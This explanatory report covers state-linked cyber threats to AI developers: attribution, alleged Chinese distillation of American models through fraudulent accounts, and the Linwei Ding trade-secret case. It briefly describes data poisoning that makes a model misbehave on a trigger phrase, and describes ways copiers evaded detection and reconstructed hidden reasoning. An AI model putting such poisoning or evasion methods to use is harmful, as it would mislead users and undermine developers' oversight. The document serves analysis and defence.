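# State-linked cyber threats to AI development and the limits of voluntary security commitments

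## What attackers want from AI developers, and how a state is linked to an attack

State-linked cyber threats to AI development are attempts by a government, or by people it directs, supports or knowingly tolerates, to steal, copy, damage or misuse AI companies' models, methods and machines. Most of the accusations are against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. AI companies and governments allied with the United States have responded largely with voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. The four accused states have not joined most of these commitments.

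This section mainly concerns the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the most important work in AI security. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The ranking is based on opinions, not a count of attacks. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from the recommendations.

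### The five targets

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. A thief can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer can't monitor its use or cut off access. Stealing the weights saves the whole cost of the training run, but it doesn't give the thief the ability to build a successor, because the weights don't include the training data, the code or the lessons of failed experiments. The stolen copy also falls behind as the developer improves its models, though the thief can slow this by training the copy further or using it to generate training data for another model. Running a large model for many users takes many chips, so weights are worth more to a state with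 big data centres than to a gang with a few servers.

Most of what a model's weights don't reveal is in algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods, code and hardware designs that make training or running a model cheaper or better. A rival who learns them still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, but can apply the knowledge to every later model as well. If a method halves the computation needed for a training run, a developer who steals it can do with its existing chips what would otherwise take twice as many. Secrets are also easier to steal than weights. Copying the weights of a large model means moving a huge file past any network monitoring, whereas an employee can remember an idea or photograph a page. Insiders, people who abuse access that an employer or contractor gave them, are therefore a particular danger to algorithmic secrets.

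Attackers can obtain a model's outputs, the answers it gives its users, without a break-in, because the developer sells them. In distillation, an engineer trains one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission. With enough answers to well-chosen questions, a cheaper model learns to give similar ones. The copier gets the original model's behaviour but not its internals. The new model resembles the original on the kinds of questions the copier asked, but it may be much weaker on others.

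An attacker may also want the developer to fail. Training a frontier model ties up large data centres for long periods, so sabotaging the machines, their power supply or their software gives a rival more time, though the rival learns nothing from it. Data poisoning is harder to notice. The attacker plants material in the training data so that the model repeats a false claim or misbehaves when a particular phrase comes up. Until someone notices, the attacker has influence over a model that other people trust. Gekker and colleagues expect data poisoning to become more likely as AI systems grow more valuable.

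Attackers may also want data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, believes that China uses cyber operations to gather large volumes of information from Britain and elsewhere, which helps it train AI models. The claim is about information in general, not AI companies' datasets in particular. It appears in Новини.LIVE's *Британська розвідка назвала Росію та Китай головними кіберзагрозами*, a Ukrainian news report on the NCSC's 2026 annual review.

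Some attackers only want to use a deployed model, as any customer does. It gives them cheap skilled labour for their other operations. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at the cybersecurity company TrendAI, said in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* that state-backed attackers can benefit from the most advanced models without owning them, because "what matters is access". A security company has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the reasoning is broadly sound. A state that cannot train a frontier model can rent one, though it then depends on the developer, who can monitor the account, refuse requests and shut the account down.

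### Attribution

A criminal gang, a business competitor and a spy agency might all want the same model weights, so the choice of target is weak evidence of who stole them. Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an operation, together with the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it.

Investigators usually start with the traces intruders leave, such as the addresses of their servers, their malicious code, the hours they worked and their mistakes. If an unusual piece of code or a particular server turned up in an earlier break-in, investigators may group the two break-ins under a label such as APT28 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). Any single clue is weak, because attackers rent servers in other countries, borrow each other's code and can work another time zone's office hours. Several clues that would be hard to fake together are much stronger evidence, but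 even they tend to point to a machine or a group rather than a government. According to *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines behind an intrusion. Finding the people, organisations or states that are legally responsible is still hard.

Intelligence from an intercepted conversation, an informant or access to the attackers' own network may show who ordered the attack. Governments rarely publish such evidence because doing so would expose the source, so outsiders have to judge the accusation by the accuser's track record.

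An indictment, or formal criminal charge, is usually the most detailed accusation the public sees, often including names, dates and email accounts. In US federal cases, a grand jury approves it after hearing only the prosecutor's side and finding probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, so many of these cases never come to trial and no defence lawyer tests the evidence.

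The 2016 break-in at the US Democratic National Committee shows how evidence linking a state to an attack can build up gradually. CrowdStrike, a private security company, linked the attack to two Russian groups, APT28 and APT29, according to *Honing Cyber Attribution*. Someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a Romanian without strong political leanings, claimed responsibility. Vladimir Putin told Bloomberg News that the Russian state had not done it. In July 2018 the US Justice Department indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and alleged that GRU officers had invented Guccifer 2.0. By then the public case against Russia was far stronger than CrowdStrike's report alone, but prosecutors had not proved it in court.

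Canada's government distinguishes three kinds of attribution in a statement reproduced by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Technical attribution identifies the actor, and both government agencies and security companies do it. Legal attribution determines whether the act counts as the state's own under international law. Political attribution is the decision to denounce someone publicly, which ministers make with diplomacy in mind. Canada also holds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution. A government may therefore identify an attacker without saying so publicly, or accuse one without showing its evidence. A joint accusation by many governments carries more diplomatic weight, but because allies share intelligence, it may rest on fewer investigations than there are signatories.

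Publicly accusing a state of a cyberattack has itself become a source of dispute. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a joint American and Chinese group writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that the two countries' differing views of public attribution were increasingly damaging the stability of their relations. One chapter of their volume discusses the legal problem of accusations that lack adequate evidence.

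### How much of an attack belongs to the state

Even a perfect identification of the hackers leaves open what their government had to do with it. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, criticised analysts for "attribution fixation", the belief that they cannot name a responsible nation until forensics has identified the attacking machines. For policymakers, Jason Healey argued, the question of who is to blame can matter more than the question of who did it. He proposed to hold nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or from their citizens, and to grade that responsibility on a spectrum of ten steps:

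1. State-prohibited: the government helps to stop the attack.
2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate: the government cooperates but is unable to stop it.
3. State-ignored: the government knows about the attack and chooses to do nothing.
4. State-encouraged: private attackers run the operation, and the government encourages them as a matter of policy.
5. State-shaped: private attackers run the operation with some support from the government.
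6. State-coordinated: the government coordinates private attackers, for instance by suggesting operational details.
7. State-ordered: the government directs private attackers to act on its behalf.
8. State-rogue-conducted: members of the government's own cyber forces attack outside its control.
9. State-executed: the government's cyber forces attack under its direct control.
10. State-integrated: government forces and private attackers carry out the attack together.

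In a hypothetical case, five hackers in a country called Norland break into a foreign AI company and copy the weights of an unreleased model. The attack is state-prohibited if Norland's police seize the servers and arrest the hackers when the company's government asks for help. It is state-ignored if the police know who the hackers are but leave the request unanswered and let them sell the weights. It is state-executed if the hackers are officers in Norland's military acting on orders.

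The three versions differ in what Norland's government did. The code, the servers and the stolen file could be identical in all three, and technical evidence from the victim's network may contain no trace of the government's conduct. Its response to a request for help can be more informative than the forensics. Asking for help is also the best answer to the worry that, under Healey's approach, attackers can route an operation through an innocent country and leave it with the blame, because a country that helps when asked would be placed on the first or second step.

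Definitions differ on where along the scale a state becomes culpable. The analysis *cyber red flags*, by the European think tank interface, counts an operation as "state-backed" if it is state-encouraged or higher on the scale. The broader term "state-linked" also covers attacks, one step lower, that a government knowingly tolerates. International law sets a stricter test. Canada interprets it as making a state responsible for non-state hackers who act on its instruction or under its direction or control, which fits state-ordered attacks much better than those a state merely encourages. A Chatham House (2026) paper on Russia's use of citizen hackers and other proxies likewise finds that the law of armed conflict makes states responsible for their proxies only in some circumstances. A government that wants deniability therefore has good reason to stay in the middle of the scale.

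Attackers' use of private contractors often makes it difficult to link an attack to a state. In December 2025, Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese technology companies over cyberattacks. One of them, i-Soon, had attacked more than 80 government and private IT systems in various countries, according to Новини.LIVE. Britain alleged that the companies' activities had links to the Chinese state, but "links" could mean anything from some support to a direct order.

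### What the four countries usually want

Public accounts of the four countries' aims come mostly from official threat assessments by their rivals. The US National Intelligence Council produces one with all the country's intelligence agencies, according to the foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Such assessments rest partly on secret sources that outsiders cannot check, but they give some idea of how common suspected state involvement is. New Zealand's cyber agency suspected state links in 86, or less than a quarter, of the 369 incidents of potential national significance that it recorded in the year to June 2026, according to *China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat* (2026).

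China's operations combine espionage with preparation for conflict. The 2025 US assessment, which MeriTalk quotes, described a campaign to gain advance access to critical infrastructure for attacks during a crisis or war. China also has the clearest motive of any state to steal AI technology. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard gave the US agencies' view that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. This aim makes theft from AI companies plausible but is not evidence of any particular theft.

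Russia uses cyber operations to spy on and destabilise its opponents, especially countries that support Ukraine. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) judged in its assessment for 2025 and 2026 that Russia's cyber programme serves Moscow's ambition to confront Canada and its allies. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, described campaigns that Russia deliberately keeps below the threshold of armed conflict, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*. Britain and EU member states blame the FSB, Russia's security service, for an attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without electricity had it succeeded.

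North Korea mainly wants money. Gabbard told Congress that its cryptocurrency thefts "probably" brought in $2 billion in 2025, which helps fund the regime and its strategic weapons. The NCSC's 2025 review, as summarised by The Independent, also lists collecting intelligence and gaining relief from international sanctions as aims. The NCSC also judged that North Korean IT workers are "almost certainly" targeting British firms by posing as freelancers from other countries. British intelligence uses that phrase for a probability of about 95 per cent or more.

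Iran's operations have largely concentrated on the Middle East, but in 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that British organisations could become targets too. A year later Horne accused Iran of malicious operations around the world, including against individuals it sees as threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. By March 2026 Iran was in open conflict with the United States, and Gabbard reported that strikes had destroyed most of Iran's ability to project conventional military power. Cyberattacks are one of the cheaper ways such a state can still retaliate, though Gabbard did not draw that conclusion.

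She cautioned against treating the four as a bloc. They cooperate selectively, mostly in pairs, and their separate interests limit that cooperation.

Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have repeatedly denied such accusations. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told New Zealand to "stop spreading lies". In *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy argued that Western countries lead in weaponizing AI and want to deny others a deterrent. The article also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic, a US AI developer, was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. These responses are relevant to what China might demand in return for a promise to stop, though not to whether it carried out a given attack.

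### Promises to protect and promises to refrain

Commitments on AI security come in two kinds. A possible victim can promise to protect, by defending itself or helping others defend themselves, and a possible attacker can promise to refrain from certain operations.

The AI company in the Norland example promises that nobody will be able to copy its weights without approval from two senior employees. If it keeps that promise, a Norland agent who bribes one employee will fail, whatever Norland thinks of the promise. But if thirty governments sign a declaration against stealing model weights and Norland does not, the weights remain just as exposed to Norland, even if all thirty governments are sincere.

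Unlike a promise to refrain from attacking, a promise to protect can work without the attacker's agreement. But the company may quietly drop the two-person rule when it slows down the work, and no law will punish it for doing so. The rule may also be too weak, because it would not stop an intruder who takes control of the computers that enforce it. RAND, a US research institute, grades developers' defences from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker they can stop, with the strongest state operations at the top.

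States do not always keep their promises of restraint. All UN members have accepted the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and the UN has agreed norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that some states routinely ignore both. In theory, the UN Security Council enforces them, but China and Russia each hold a veto there.

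## US allegations that Chinese companies copy American models through their outputs

US officials and AI developers allege that Chinese AI companies used false accounts and resellers to collect millions of answers from American models, then trained their own models on those answers, a practice known as distillation. The accusations don't involve a break-in. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six companies by name, and China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless the next day. Nobody disputes that distillation is an ordinary technique, so the accusations depend largely on how the companies got the answers and what they gained from them.

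### How distillation works

One model, called the teacher, supplies answers used to train another, called the student. Engineers first choose questions that test a skill the student lacks, since it learns little from questions it can already answer. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

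The engineers collect the teacher's answers, ideally with its reasoning. The answer to a hard mathematics problem teaches the student very little by itself, but the worked steps teach it a method it can use on other problems. Developers call these steps a chain of thought. Some hide the full version from customers, so copiers try to get it indirectly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The result may differ from the reasoning Claude used, but it can still be good training material.

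Developers have to remove bad examples, because a student model learns its teacher's mistakes as readily as its successes. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.

Training works token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The student receives the question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token the teacher produced. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, while 0.9 gives about 0.1. The software adds up the penalties over the whole answer and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the total. After thousands of examples, the student tends to produce what the teacher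 would have produced, including on similar questions outside its training data. An engineer who owns the teacher can also use the probabilities it gave to all the other tokens, which contain more information than the text. Outsiders usually have only the text.

The teacher model can also score the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to give such scores. Because the student learns from scores instead of imitating the teacher's answers, it can in principle find solutions that the teacher would have missed.

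With either method, the copier gets none of the teacher's internals, needs computing power, and has to collect more outputs whenever the teacher improves. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was monitoring a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using American models to develop biological weapons or attack computers. This is plausible, because a company copying a model wants useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went further. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes him as writing that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols"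 from the resulting models. But a distilled model that never learned to refuse has no such safeguards to remove, and its safety depends on what its own developer adds. DeepSeek does seem to care about some restrictions. According to Anthropic, it had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

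Much distillation is uncontroversial. AI developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Anthropic itself calls the method legitimate. A factory that needs a model only to read maintenance reports can use a smaller, specialised one. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes support for this kind of distillation.

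### The allegations from 2024 to September 2026

The law and policy journal Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the interface other companies' software uses to send questions to its models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

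OpenAI complained in a letter to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates the accusation to 12 February 2026. In April, Mahmood, a policy analyst, cited the letter in written testimony to the same committee. He described the conduct as a breach of the companies' terms of service and said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations.

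That February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, a figure that Lawfare, a US national security publication, also reported. In September, Google said some campaigns had used more than 100 million prompts. Neither number shows who sent the prompts. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of the damage, since the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers for their experiment.

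In the most detailed company account, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers who run large networks of accounts. According to Anthropic, one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers.

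Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. A programmer who works with Claude all day could reach that number within weeks, so a limit on single accounts would reveal little. The number per account varied widely, though. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means at least 3,400 exchanges per account even if there were almost a thousand of them. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts on the same narrow skill.

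On 23 April Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" with tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the accused as "China-backed", but Kratsios had said only where they were mainly based, not who supported them. He promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare's commentators welcomed the speed of the response but were "underwhelmed" by the measures. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asking US diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported.

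Anthropic next accused a much bigger company, Alibaba. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Avcioglu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*). That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, well within what an ordinary customer might send. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that Anthropic also complained that Alibaba had continued after the White House memo.

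The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the US government's fullest accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. One of the six, Z.AI, signed international safety commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The table compares the agencies' claims with Anthropic's counts, which cover only Claude.

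| Company | When, according to the agencies | What it allegedly copied | Anthropic's count of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | since at least late 2024 | reasoning, writing, legal and other specialised tasks, for R1 and V3 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models | over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation, for Qwen | 28.8 million (April to June 2026) |
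| MiniMax | late 2025 | reasoning and software engineering, for M2 | over 13 million |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | coding and the ability to act as an agent, for Step 4 | – |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | chain-of-thought reasoning | – |

### The public evidence

Anthropic says it attributed its February cases "with high confidence". It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Together these clues would be strong evidence, but Anthropic published its conclusions and described its methods without releasing the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it has long supported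 controls on exports of advanced chips to China and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

The agencies' advisory names the American models that each company allegedly distilled, but some of these details are questionable. The DeepSeek list covers the training of R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", yet it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, which may explain the entry, but in that case the advisory's dates are wrong. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so nobody needs a false account to train on its outputs. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

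Chinese researchers' own publications are the best evidence that outsiders can check. Alibaba's staff described training Qwen models on GPT-4's answers. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported in February 2026 that they had used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents and trained a smaller model on those plans. These papers show that some Chinese developers have trained models on American outputs. They don't prove the use of fraudulent accounts or anything like the scale that Anthropic and the agencies allege, so the public has to rely on the accusers for those claims.

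The evidence of a role for the Chinese state is weaker. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies claim awareness, not direction, and qualify even that claim. US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. On Healey's scale, awareness without action would make the campaigns state-ignored, which falls short of state-backed.

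China's regulators knew of the complaints by July 2026, because US Commerce Department officials raised them at meetings in Chengdu, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. But the agencies' claim goes back to late 2024, and what Beijing knew then is much less clear. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general, which is a standard technique, but they don't tell companies to distil American models and fall well short of encouraging fraud.

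### How much of China's progress it explains

The accusers share the language of "industrial-scale" copying but differ on how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic says recent advances depend on it "in significant part". Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

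The published quantities don't show how much distillation helped DeepSeek. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude are about 1 per cent of the total Anthropic reported in February. Even at a generous 5,000 tokens each, they would come to 750 million tokens, whereas DeepSeek reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 20,000 times as many. But developers use most of their training data in a long first stage, in which the model learns language and general knowledge. They usually add distilled answers later, when they teach the model to reason, write code or follow instructions, and a few thousand good examples can make a difference at that stage. DeepSeek may also have taken far more from other American models than from Claude.

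The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July, claiming it was about as good. If these dates are a fair guide, Moonshot had only weeks with Fable 5. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one from scratch, so most of K3's abilities probably came from Moonshot's own work or from earlier copying.

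The agencies also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which surprised investors in early 2025, is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. If the distillation was as extensive as the agencies allege, the cost of the data would be another substantial omission.

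An outsider could measure the effect of the American answers only by training the same model twice, with and without them, and comparing the results. The companies could run this experiment, but they have no reason to publish it. Until someone publishes such a comparison, an official's claim that copying is "the main reason" remains an opinion, and the evidence supports little more than calling it "one important factor".

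Even a modest contribution from distillation could matter more in future. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If models increasingly do the work of AI researchers, a company that copies an American model's skill at coding and research also gets help building its next model. The Shanghai researchers, by contrast, warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

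### Whether it is theft

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Anthropic alleged that the three companies had violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions, though Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as a violation of "corporate law". Breaking such terms is normally a breach of contract, for which the injured company can close the account or sue. It isn't theft in the ordinary sense, and Reuters states that distillation is not illegal.

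Copyright doesn't help the developers much, because US law protects works by human authors, and a text that Claude wrote on its own generally has no copyright to infringe. Trade secret law is more promising because it forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. A developer could argue that opening thousands of accounts under false identities is misrepresentation, and that the chain of thought it hides from customers is a secret. The argument is weaker for ordinary answers, which the developer sells to anyone who pays. The law also permits reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, and a company that only bought answers and trained a model on them could claim to have done that. So the false accounts and the attempts to reconstruct hidden reasoning matter more to the charge of theft than the training does.

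Some US officials make a similar distinction. The Commerce Department's delegation in Chengdu warned that "some activities" could amount to intellectual-property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who threatened sanctions in July, spoke of "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft", which implies that not all distillation is theft.

American developers trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, much of it without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. This history makes it harder for the companies to argue that training on someone else's text is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

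### China's reply

China's embassy in Washington dismissed the White House memo in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on 9 September. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* carries its statement in English. The ministry's spokesperson said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones. The spokesperson also said that research reports by US companies show that these companies have "extensively distilled Chinese models".

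That charge of double standards has some force against Americans who treat distillation as an attack in itself, but much less against the specific allegations. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it. American companies therefore have permission to distil R1, which Anthropic and OpenAI have refused for their own models.

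The ministry responds that the refusal is itself unfair. It accuses US companies of abusing their market dominance by putting "overly broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements, and says the agencies' accusations serve to justify these terms. On this view, a Chinese company that gets around the restrictions is evading a monopolist. This is a real argument about competition, but not a denial that the companies used false accounts. None of the six responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

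National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* paraphrases the ministry as threatening "firm countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The ministry also said it was willing to discuss AI between governments. In private, Chinese officials have been a little more accommodating. According to a US official, they defended distillation at Chengdu as standard practice but said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins, which suggests that Beijing has no settled policy of encouraging such collection.

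### The recommended defences and their costs to honest users

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they learn with each other. These measures don't need China's consent, but they are all difficult for a company whose business is selling the same answers to its other customers.

To detect copying, the agencies suggest stronger identity checks and watching for signs such as round-the-clock use without idle periods or new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these and others. Many of the signs also fit a start-up that has automated its customer service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that each of the common methods for collecting a model's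 reasoning also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical challenge.

The small share of copiers among all customers makes this worse. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags one in 200 honest accounts would flag 22,500 copiers and almost 50,000 honest customers, so about two in three flagged accounts would be innocent. The same problem arises with any rare offence. Looking for coordination between accounts helps, because honest customers seldom both share payment details and send the same prompts at the same time. But coordination is a less reliable sign when a reseller's network mixes copiers with genuine customers, as Anthropic describes.

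A provider can make its answers less useful for training without making them wrong. It can show less of the reasoning, reach the answer by a different route each time, or vary the style. It can also switch a suspect to a weaker model without notice. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes in this way, because their tests would otherwise measure the wrong thing. Ordinary customers get no such notice. The Next Web objects that the US government is advising companies to secretly degrade service for people against whom they have proved nothing. A programmer flagged by mistake would get worse code without being told why.

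Copiers may also cope with altered answers better than honest customers do. The agencies report that the Chinese companies test the quality of the outputs they collect to detect such countermeasures, while someone who asks a model about a contract or a medical test is less likely to check the answer. Developers could also add controlled random noise to a model's outputs, a technique called differential privacy, but this makes the answers less accurate for everyone.

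Sharing information is the most promising of the three recommendations, since copiers deliberately spread their requests over several developers and cloud companies. Requests that look harmless to each company may be obvious as copying when the companies combine their information. Anthropic says that it already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The main drawback for honest customers is a loss of privacy, because the indicators include internet addresses, query volumes and the timing of requests. A customer whom one company wrongly suspects may also come under suspicion at several others.

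## The theft of AI chip and supercomputer secrets from Google

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's secrets about AI chips and supercomputers to his personal cloud account. Meanwhile, he was negotiating a job at one Chinese start-up and planning to found another. Unlike the distillation cases, this one went to trial, so defence lawyers could test the evidence. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government.

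The charges and the figures changed as the case went on. The table draws on two Justice Department announcements, EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (a reprint) and the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and for the sentence on NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

| Date | Event | Charges and amounts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Indictment | 4 counts of trade secret theft; more than 500 files |
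| February 2025 | Superseding indictment, which replaced the first | 7 counts of theft and 7 of economic espionage; more than 1,000 files |
| 29 January 2026 | Verdict after an 11-day trial | guilty on all 14 counts; more than 2,000 pages |
| 20 August 2026 | Judge's ruling | acquittal on the 7 espionage counts; the 7 theft convictions stand |
| 1 September 2026 | Sentence | 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release, over $189,000 in restitution |

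The page counts also differ between accounts. According to The Wire China, a magazine that followed the trial in detail, Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 2,425 of them, in 105 documents, contained trade secrets.

Both sides are appealing. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction for theft.

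### What Ding took

The documents described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Some covered the design of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips Google developed for AI, and of its systems built from graphics processing units (GPUs), the more common type of AI chip. Others covered the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

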